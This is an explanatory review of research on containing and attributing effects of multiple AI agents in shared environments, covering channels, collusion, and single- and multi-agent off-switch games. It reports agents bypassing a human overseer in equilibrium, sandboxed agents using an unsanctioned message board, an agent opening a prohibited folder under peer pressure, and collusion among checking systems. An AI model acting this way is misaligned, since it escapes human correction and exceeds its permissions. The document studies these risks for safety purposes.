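# Containment and attribution of effects when several AI agents share an environment

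## What containment and attribution mean when several agents share an environment

An AI agent is a system that observes, decides and acts over many steps, usually through software tools. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this repeating loop of planning, acting and observing to distinguish an agent from a model that answers a single prompt. One running copy of a model is an instance. A company that starts fifty copies of the same coding agent has fifty agents running on the same model, each with its own task and history of what it has read.

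A shared environment is anything that several agents can read or change, such as a code repository, a market or a network service. A channel is any route, intended or not, by which one agent's actions can inform or influence another. A file that one agent writes and another later opens is a channel, even if it carries no message between them. In their talks with industry, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations connect agents on purpose, but agents that work for different people in one organisation may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

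Containment means keeping the effects of an agent or group of agents within set bounds, and it includes being able to stop the agent or group. A common tool is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The bounds for a single agent can be a list of what it may access or change. When several agents share an environment, whoever writes the list also has to know the channels between them, because an agent that lacks permission for some action can ask another that has it, and the second may treat the request as already approved.

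### Three questions inside attribution

Attribution covers three separate questions: which instance took which step, what was necessary for the effect to happen, and which person or organisation has to explain the effect, repair it or pay.

Suppose three agents work on the repository behind a payment service. Agent A cuts the service's database timeout from thirty seconds to five. Agent B deletes the code that retries timed-out requests, because it almost never ran under the thirty-second timeout. Agent C releases both changes together. The next day the database slows down, and one request in ten takes eight seconds. The service drops those requests, and payments fail.

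An investigator who opens the release log will see that C put the faulty version into service. But C made no difference to the outcome if a scheduled job would have released the same code an hour later. The changes by A and B did make a difference, but only in combination. Under the old time limit, the slow requests would have finished, and with the retry code still in place, about nine in ten of them would have succeeded on a second try. The company may not hold any of the agents' owners responsible. If the head of the payments team decided that agents could merge changes without anyone testing them together, the company will probably hold her responsible first.

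The records can also make attribution harder. If A and B both commit under one service account, the log lists both changes under the same name, so an investigator can work out exactly which changes mattered without learning which instance made each one.

Researchers divide attribution in slightly different ways. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) focuses on causal attribution and considers how the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently. Formal measures of each agent's share of responsibility start from this comparison.

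Sometimes harm results from many individually reasonable actions, and an investigator can attribute it only to the participating agents as a set. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. They distinguish it from two more ordinary problems, an incomplete record and a complete record in which the decisive step is hard to find. Better record-keeping helps with those two problems but would not help much with the payment failure, where an investigator with perfect logs would see both changes and still have no reason to blame A over B.

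### Four designs

How hard these questions are depends on who runs the agents and what connects them.

A single agent has channels to its tools and to whatever those tools reach, but none to other agents. It leaves one transcript, the record of its messages, reasoning and tool use, and its operator can stop it by ending one process and withdrawing one set of credentials. Reid and colleagues treat attribution in this case as ordinary record-keeping. They also warn that builders classify too many systems as single-agent. A customer-service agent designed for human customers becomes part of a two-agent system when a customer sends an agent instead.

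An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents; commercial coding tools already work this way. The intended channels run between the orchestrator and its sub-agents, but sub-agents that edit the same files also have a channel to each other, whether or not the designer accounted for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists clear accountability as an advantage of a central manager, because all the decisions are made in one place, but notes that a confused manager brings down the entire system. This accountability requires recording the handoffs between agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent delegates a task to another, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log includes the second agent's call but not the first agent's delegation.

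Stopping such a system at the orchestrator can also fail, since sub-agents may keep running after their parent has stopped. The remedies Reid and colleagues list include shutdown signals that pass down the chain and time limits that end stray agents by default.

Developers also run many copies of an agent side by side and intend them to be isolated. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) includes an independent design of this kind, in which the agents exchange nothing and a final step joins their outputs end to end. However, the copies may share machines, networks or services, and any of these can become a channel between them. Redwood Research's Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. Each copy leaves its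 own transcript, but developers who assume the copies have no contact have no reason to keep a record across them. Stopping the agents is comparatively simple while one operator controls all the machines, since that operator can end one copy or all of them.

Isolated copies can also act alike without any channel between them, because they have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which even different models, when both got a question wrong, gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Fifty copies that make the same mistake in the same hour may therefore appear to be conspiring when they are not.

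Finally, agents can be peers with different owners and nobody in charge. They meet in a market, on a platform or on the open internet, and any of them may affect any other, by message or by changing something that others later read. No one can list these channels in advance. Each owner has records only from its own organisation, so an investigator has to join logs that nobody designed to fit together. Each owner can stop only its own agents. Any further containment depends largely on whoever runs the shared environment. A platform can ban an agent, and a market can have a circuit breaker, which automatically halts activity once it crosses some threshold. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where the owners have agreed to common rules from open ones with no central authority. In the open ones, there may be nobody with the authority to order a halt.

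Current agents also seem to cope worst with this last arrangement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and replies, but have trouble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The paper draws on the company's experiments with groups of its Claude agents.

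### Why other learners change the problem

Having several agents in one environment would complicate containment and attribution even if each agent's behavior never changed. But agents adapt, and when one does, it changes the environment for the others.

The standard description comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Write s for the current state of the environment, aᵢ for the action of agent i, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the other agents taken together. The environment has fixed rules: P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The others have a joint policy, π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), which gives the probability of each combination of their actions in state s. From agent i's side the environment is then

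Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ. Agent i faces the rules averaged over whatever the others tend to do.

Suppose two agents share a repository, and agent i deletes a file that looks unused. The build breaks only if, at the same moment, the other agent adds code that needs the file. The other agent does this one time in ten, so agent i's deletion breaks the build with probability 0.1. If the other agent starts adding such code half the time, the probability rises to 0.5, although the repository, its rules and agent i's own behaviour have not changed.

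*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that if the other agents' policies are stationary, those agents are effectively part of the environment, and agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Once the others learn, the problem becomes non-stationary, meaning that its probabilities change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that the guarantees proved for a single learner then no longer hold. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where one player leans towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first adjusts to that, and the two may never stop adjusting.

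Containment test results can become outdated when the other agents in the environment change. An operator who measured the 0.1 tested agent i alongside particular agents, and the number may be different alongside others. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states more generally that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the objective environment stay the same.

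A related difficulty is that attribution relies on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened had one agent acted differently, and these have to specify how the other agents would have behaved. For example, if agent A had left the time limit alone, one investigator might assume that agent B would still have deleted the repeat code, while another might let B's behaviour change in response to A's. The two could reach different verdicts from the same log.

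This theory assumes agents whose weights, the numerical parameters of the model, change as they learn. Language-model agents typically run on fixed weights and adapt within a run, because each step depends on what the agent has read so far, including what other agents wrote. The effect on other agents is much the same, since they still have to deal with an agent whose behaviour changes. But this adaptation needs no training, and it ends with the run unless the agents keep notes or files that carry it over.

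The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list over four days while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The belief persisted in stored memory and in the shared files, without any retraining.

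In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes a test at the security company Check Point that measured how an agent adapts during a run. The agent could finish its report only by opening a prohibited folder, and before each step it read a board with updates from ten teammates. It opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed its position and in 98% when eight did. The size of that effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers scripted every teammate and tuned the task so that the agent began near an even chance of breaking the rule. The test was also the vendor's own. It still shows that one model behaved very differently when its teammates' posts changed.

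### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues tested this by giving two copies of GPT-3.5 extra training, one on the US convention for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The test was small and the models are now long out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on weak models, because each convention works well when all the agents follow it and fails when some follow the other. Agents that learn together also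 face an attribution problem of their own, known as credit assignment, because they cannot easily tell whose action produced a good or bad result.

Conflict arises when objectives differ but overlap, and the agents end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any. This definition covers far more than fighting, including milder cases such as an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

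Collusion is cooperation that people did not want and that usually harms someone else, as when sellers keep prices high together. Lawyers and economists call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when there is no explicit agreement. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for AI agents, whose communication may look nothing like human communication and whose choices can match because of a common cause, such as shared training, without any contact. Collusion matters for containment because several proposed safety schemes use one AI system to check another and fail if the two cooperate.

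They expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse as models become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives diverge from the outcome people want. The taxonomy is useful for that forecast, but it sorts failures by the agents' objectives and doesn't identify which agent caused them. The payment failure counts as miscoordination if A and B were both working towards a reliable service, but classifying it that way doesn't answer any of the three attribution questions.

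The evidence varies in kind and strength. A proof can establish whether limits on each agent guarantee a limit on the group, but only for agents that fit its assumptions. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of grouping by giving the same task to a single agent and to a group, though the tasks are artificial and the models date quickly. Researchers need failures with known causes to test an attribution method, and they seldom know the cause of a real failure. Market data record effects at full scale but usually don't show what each algorithm did. Incident reports cover real agents and real damage, but each describes a case that can't be repeated, and investigators often depend on the company involved for access. Proposed safeguards rest on all of this evidence, and many have not yet been tested against agents that adapt to them.

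## Theory of containment: whether limits on each agent hold for the group

A property composes if a group of agents has it whenever every member has it. Some limits compose. If no agent in a group can write to a database, and nothing the agents can reach will write to it for them, the group can't change that database. Other limits don't compose. Suppose a company lets one agent read the payroll but not send email, and lets a second agent send email but not read the payroll. Neither can email out a salary alone, but together they can if the first agent writes the figure into a file that the second one opens. Similarly, if each of fifty agents keeps to a spending limit of 100 dollars, the group may still spend 5,000 dollars.

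Inspection settles cases like these. It is much less obvious whether a limit holds for a group when it depends on the members' choices, such as waiting for a person's approval before acting. Designers of AI systems also disagree about whether dividing work among several agents makes the whole system easier or harder to contain. The answers to both questions depend on the channels between the agents.

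### Any shared resource can be a channel

Butler Lampson's 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program is forbidden to send messages, it could leak the data through its other effects on its surroundings. For example, it could hide data in a bill, which the owner has to see to collect payment. In general, any resource that one program can change and another can observe is a channel between them, whatever the resource's intended purpose.

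Lampson also gave the rule that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. For agents, this means the limits on one agent must cover every agent it can enlist.

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of agents, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. An engineer who took one minute to check each of those pairs would need about 500 days without a break.

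In practice, a designer can list shared resources instead of checking each pair of agents. A single shared folder connects all 719,400 pairs, and closing it disconnects them all if they have no other route. The list may be short, but a single resource left off it may connect all the agents. The formula counts possible connections, most of which may never carry anything harmful, and it leaves out effects that take three or more agents to produce.

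### The case for many agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a task with limited scope and duration, rather than one agent with broad goals. Drexler's example is a machine translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Making the system more intelligent doesn't widen that goal. He also argues that pursuing self-preservation or extra resources is a waste of effort for a short, bounded task, and that developers can train systems not to waste effort. This is his answer to the many arguments about dangerous AI that start from the observation that self-preservation and extra resources help with almost any long-term goal.

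Narrow roles also allow narrow permissions. An agent that only extracts figures from invoices doesn't need permission to make payments, so if a fraudulent invoice misleads it, the direct damage is limited to a wrong figure. A person or another agent still has to act on that figure, which gives a second chance to catch the mistake, particularly if the agents pass work to one another in language that a person can read. A single model may do the same work in internal computations that nobody can reliably interpret. Drexler has since used the term "open agencies" for systems that combine AI components with human guidance, in contrast to opaque, unitary agents.

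His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes one such division of labour, in which no component both writes a plan and approves it. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance and report to people.

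All of this fails if the critics cooperate with the systems they are meant to criticise. In Drexler's view, collusion depends on circumstances that a designer can influence. The 2019 report lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder, and the later essay adds the condition about communication.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few actors need to take part | many actors need to take part |
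| it succeeds even if some actors refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the actors have similar histories and objectives | their histories differ and some objectives conflict |
| information can flow between any two actors | information flows only through limited routes |
| the actors decide repeatedly and can observe one another | each decides once and sees little of the others |
| all the actors know these circumstances | they lack shared knowledge of the circumstances |

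Drexler argues that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, varied critics find more errors, and a component usually needs only the information relevant to its own task. He concludes that adding more untrustworthy components can make a well-designed system safer.

The first two rows determine whether adding agents helps. A larger group makes a harmful plan less likely to succeed if every agent must join, but more likely if only a few must. Suppose each agent would independently join with probability 0.9, and the plan fails unless everyone joins. Ten agents would all join about 35% of the time, and fifty agents about 0.5% of the time. If the plan instead needs only two participants, and each agent would join with probability 0.01, the chance that at least two join is about 0.4% among ten agents and almost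 certain among 1,200.

Both calculations assume that the agents decide independently, but copies of one model given the same information may not. If fifty copies all reach the same decision, the chance that every one of them joins stays at 0.9, and the extra forty-nine add no protection. The unsigned post *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* makes the related complaint that the identical copies of ChatGPT people use look less like a diverse set of services than Drexler's forecast had led readers to expect.

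Critics reply more generally that if twenty systems far more intelligent than their designers would all gain by cooperating, the designers should not be confident that they have prevented it. The systems may find a way to cooperate that nobody thought of. Drexler responds to this kind of worst case by arguing that such capable systems would also realise that the group includes judges and competitors unlike themselves, and that colluding to deceive them is risky. He asks the critics to state the assumptions under which collusion is robust.

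Drexler quotes another objection, that the services will either be too weak to matter or include one capable enough to raise the entire alignment problem by itself. He replies that his argument about collusion never required weak components. That is correct, but the argument then depends heavily on the conditions in the table, and common designs violate several of them. For example, a team of agents that are built on one model, share a memory, and can message one another freely falls mostly in the left-hand column.

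### The case for one agent

A single agent has no other agents to interact with, leaves one transcript and stops when its operator ends one process. Its developers can also test the same system they will deploy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper mostly about groups, accepts that most existing safety methods suit single agents. If a highly capable system first appears as one agent at one institution, its developers can in principle measure what it can do, assess its objectives and add safeguards before releasing it.

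The argument for a single-agent design depends very little on what the agent is like, because with only one agent there are no routes between components. Drexler's case depends on the components differing and holding each other in check, and a designer may be wrong about both.

Using a single agent also removes the separation between permissions. In the payroll example, one agent that does both jobs can read the salaries and send the email without a channel to another agent. Dividing a fixed set of permissions between two agents can't let them do more together than one agent with all the permissions could, and it adds an obstacle because they have to pass information to each other. The comparison changes if the company gives its new agents more access so they can take on more work, which is usually why companies add agents. Even with the permissions held fixed, dividing them leaves the company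 with two records to join and two processes to stop.

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect many agents, whichever design is safer. The most capable model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper or more specialised ones and build systems that route work among them. Even if an organisation runs a single agent, its customers may send their own agents.

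Which design is easier to contain therefore depends on the type of failure. Separate agents with separate permissions protect better against one component making a mistake or being deceived, while a single agent protects better against components combining in unforeseen ways. A single agent is also easier to stop, provided it allows people to stop it.

### Treating the population as the thing to contain

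Tomašev and colleagues argue that this choice between designs may miss the main risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which is generally intelligent. In their small-scale example, a financial report, one agent delegates the search for company filings to a second, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. The group can produce an analysis that no member could produce alone, so testing each member separately would not reveal what the group can do.

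The paper predicts that agents will combine more readily than people do. Agents exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and can all report directly to a single coordinator, without the layers of management that a large company needs. Standard protocols that let agents find and call one another make them easier still to combine. A patchwork could grow slowly as agents acquire skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better system for assigning tasks, and it might go unrecognised for a while. The paper suggests watching for coalitions that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

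Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services model as a precedent, because he too expects high capability to come from many limited systems. But he regards that structure as a source of safety, while they think it needs containing. Another disagreement is whether a group can itself be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues say that groups may have goals distinct from those of their members, as corporations do. Drexler warned against this kind of inference in 2019. A whole economy tends to accumulate resources and improve its technology, but he thought that attributing a will to it was only a loose analogy, and that the same would hold for a network of services.

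Drexler may well be right about wills, but the containment problem exists whether or not a network of agents amounts to a mind. A bank run, for example, can happen without any collective intention, because depositors react to one another. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the narrower problem as a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the system is safe, which opens when agents delegate to one another and combine their abilities.

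Tomašev and colleagues propose putting a boundary around the population of agents. Agents would trade with one another inside a controlled market, cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. Market design is one of four layers of protection, along with safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Tomašev and colleagues note that the layers give strong protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer independently misses one problem in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all four, but as many as one in ten could get through if the layers miss the same problems.

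An obvious objection is that nobody controls the population of agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), on which the proposal builds, classifies agent economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how permeable their boundaries are. A spontaneous economy with fully permeable boundaries amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy, and the paper treats this as the default. Moving from that to an insulated economy would require an authority that could make separate owners use it. Many owners would want their agents connected to real customers and real money, and requiring a person to check each output would remove much of the speed they were paying for. Tomašev and colleagues present their framework as preparation for large future networks rather than a description of present ones. Their argument that testing individual agents is insufficient is stronger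 than their argument that a market boundary would hold.

### The off-switch game with one agent

All of these designs assume that people can stop an agent. A developer can enforce this from outside the agent, for example by controlling the machine it runs on. Theorists have also studied when an agent that could disable its off switch would leave the switch alone. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it is willing to let the people in charge correct it or switch it off.

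*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; tell the human what it intends and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off; or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know U.

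Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1. Switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot does best by letting the human decide, which is worth 4 more than acting at once.

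In general, if π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks that both good and bad values are possible. The human's decision is useful to the robot because it carries information about U. A switch that went off at random would carry none, and the robot would have no reason to preserve it.

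The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose that in the numerical example the human decides wrongly with probability e, whichever value is the true one. Waiting is then worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting only if e is below 4/9, or about 44%. A robot that was certain of the +10 would do better to act if there was any chance of a mistaken refusal. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler. In this model, corrigibility depends on both the agent's uncertainty and the human's reliability, so an agent becomes less corrigible as it becomes more confident.

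### The off-switch game with several agents

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that are corrigible individually are also corrigible as a group. Each of n agents can take its own action, wait or switch itself off. The agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. One human oversees them all, knows the true value of every outcome, and decides for those that wait. The agents and the human all receive the same payoff, so their interests don't conflict, but the agents may disagree about what the payoff will be. Each agent knows what the others believe.

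The paper analyses two agents in detail. If only agent 1 acts, everyone receives u₁, and if only agent 2 acts, everyone receives u₂. If both act, everyone receives f(u₁, u₂), where f describes how the two actions combine. The human is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one, but sometimes chooses wrongly. The human approves a single action worth u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where e is the base of natural logarithms and β measures the human's unreliability. At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

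The paper calls an agent individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when all the other agents are off. Its definition for a group uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers acting or switching off to waiting.

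The paper's main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. Agent 1 controls the first and agent 2 the second, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects a value of 0.48 on average from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other. These beliefs all follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. The table below shows the agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first in each cell.

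| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With agent 2 off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The same holds for agent 2 when agent 1 is off, so each agent is corrigible on its own.

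If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 would now do worse by going back to waiting. The only equilibrium is for both agents to bypass the manager, although each expects a better result if both wait. If an agent waits, the fallible manager might run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent considers the bad one. Launching its own campaign prevents that outcome.

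### When corrigibility composes

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility does compose when f is a simple sum, u₁ + u₂. Agent 2's choice then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it doesn't affect which option is better. For example, say each agent has a separate action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, and the human makes no mistakes. If agent 2 acts at once, agent 1 expects 1 + 1 = 2 from acting and 5 + 1 = 6 from waiting. Waiting is better by 4, the same as when agent 1 was alone. The proof covers any number of agents and any beliefs for which the expected values exist.

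For other ways of combining actions, the paper reduces the question to the single-agent game. If agent 2 is going to act anyway, agent 1 decides only whether to add its own action, whose marginal contribution is z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂. Agent 1 will wait only if it would also wait in the single-agent game with an action worth z. For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this requires |μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

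The condition fails for the advertising agents. For agent 1 alone, the mean is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so it waits. When agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, because launching its own campaign also takes 40% of the budget away from the other. This contribution has a mean of 0.384, but its variance is only 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. The mean is now well above the limit, so agent 1 no longer waits.

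A smaller change can have the same effect. If two actions together are worth u₁ + u₂ plus a bonus of 0.15, an agent whose own action has an expected value of 0.4 has a marginal contribution of 0.55. With σ and β equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so the agent acts. Two agents with identical beliefs would both act, so this case requires no disagreement.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge rather than robust". This is right about guarantees, since any constant bonus, however small, would push some agent over the limit. It is less clear that most agents are near the limit. An agent whose action has an expected value of 0 would keep waiting with any bonus up to 0.5. In a footnote, they claim that failures are the norm across many ways of combining actions, but they leave the supporting plots to an extended version.

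An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues used a different example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. If both systems wait, each side gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria here, so a credible promise to wait would be enough to produce the better result. Better communication between agents could therefore fix this kind of failure, but it would not help by itself in the advertising case, where agent 1 gains by acting even when it is certain that agent 2 will wait.

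### Which assumptions matter

Much of the result depends on human error. If the manager never made a mistake, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, however the actions combined, because it would only give a perfect judge more options. The advertising example requires the manager to be a rather poor judge. Under the paper's formula, if β were 0.4 instead of 1, the manager would approve a campaign worth −1 about 8% of the time instead of 27%. Agent 1 would then no longer gain by acting when agent 2 acted, so the equilibrium in which both act would disappear.

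The model also assumes that the human knows the value of every combination of actions, which a reviewer who sees one agent's change at a time does not. Even a perfectly corrigible group can therefore be badly contained. In the payment failure described earlier, a reviewer could reasonably have approved each change separately, so both agents could have waited for approval and the failure would still have happened.

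Agrawal and colleagues also leave out agents that act in turn, update their beliefs after watching one another, or answer to different people. They suggest that some of these features might help and others might make matters worse. Their most practical suggestion is to design systems in which the agents' actions are nearly additive. For the advertising firm, that could mean giving each campaign its own budget, so that launching one takes nothing from the other.

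Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a related model in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. Each of two agents either chooses between two actions or asks the human, who makes the right decision with a fixed probability. In the paper's terms, the game is corrigible when its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask. The first example is two industrial robots that are unsure which of them should process which resource. Under each possible assignment, each robot has one best action regardless of what the other does. Both robots ask the human for a range of beliefs, and they ask more readily when the human is more reliable.

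Dable-Heath and colleagues then let the agents be unsure whether their interests conflict. In the conflicting version, each agent's best choice depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. Under some beliefs about whether their interests conflict, an agent asks the supervisor less often as the supervisor becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive. It means that a company could improve its human oversight and get less deference from its agents. But they also found a range of beliefs in which the only equilibrium was for both agents to ask, and they propose that designers keep systems within that range.

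The paper also studies a defender that faces an adversary and can ask a human for advice. The defender has an incentive to ask if it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs and believes the human is fully rational and on its side. It has no positive incentive to ask a human who chooses at random, and no incentive at all to ask one who reliably picks the worse action. More adversaries and more possible actions make the calculation harder, and the paper predicts that agents will defer less as a result.

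Agrawal and colleagues show that individual corrigibility does not guarantee group corrigibility, which is compatible with Dable-Heath and colleagues' finding that some groups are corrigible. To use the second finding, a designer would have to know the agents' beliefs about the payoffs and the supervisor, and keep those beliefs within the range where the group is corrigible. Dable-Heath and colleagues ask whether agents that learn might "'learn their way' out of the corrigibility region".

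No one knows how to measure a quantity like σ or β in a language model, or whether these quantities describe how such a model weighs its options. A model might wait for approval because its training rewarded waiting, without estimating the supervisor's reliability. Operators therefore can't use the games to predict how often real agents will bypass a person. The games do give operators a reason to test agents together, and to vary how the agents' actions combine and how reliable the supervisor is, because an agent can pass every test alone and still act without approval when another agent is present.

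## Theory of attribution: how much of an effect belongs to each agent

An investigator who knows which agent took each step still has to work out how much each step mattered. Nearly every method for doing this relies on counterfactuals. The methods give the same answer in simple cases but different answers when several agents' actions overlap or combine, which happens often in a shared environment.

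### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that act. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer list, the deletion caused the loss because the list would otherwise still exist.

The test can give misleading results when two agents are involved. Suppose A and B each send a command to shut down a server, and one command is enough. If either command had been missing, the other would still have shut the server down, so neither passes the test and the outage seems to have no cause. Now suppose the server shuts down only if it receives both commands. Each command passes, because the server would have stayed up without it. An investigator who attributes to each agent everything it caused will then count two outages when there was only one. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015)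 illustrates both cases with lightning and an arsonist's match. In one case, either is enough to burn down a forest, and in the other, both are needed.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording and investigating what groups of agents do, warns that an adversary can drive each agent's but-for effect towards zero by spreading a harmful act across redundant agents. The design therefore compares how much harm would have been averted by stopping the whole group with how much would have been averted by stopping each agent alone. The harm came from the combination if stopping the group would have made a large difference but stopping any single member would have made none.

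### Actual causes

The but-for test also fails when one act causes an effect that another act would otherwise have caused. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say that her throw broke it and Billy's didn't.

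Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in *Causes and Explanations*, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It covers actual causes, meaning causes of a particular event, as opposed to general tendencies such as smoking causing cancer. The definition starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. In the 2015 version, an act or a set of acts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

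- The acts and the outcome really happened.
- There are other facts of the case such that, if those facts stayed as they were, changing the acts would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. No fact can be held fixed so that the bottle would have survived without Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock would have hit it whatever he did.

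Agent C, which released the faulty code in the payment failure described earlier, is in Suzy's position. C's release fails the but-for test because a scheduled job would have released the same code an hour later. But the job did not release it. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes C's release, the payments go through, so C's release was an actual cause.

The definition also separates the two server cases. Each command is a cause by itself if both are necessary, but if either is enough, only the pair is a cause, and each command is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts each command as a cause in both cases, because it allows an investigator to imagine that B sent no command even though B did.

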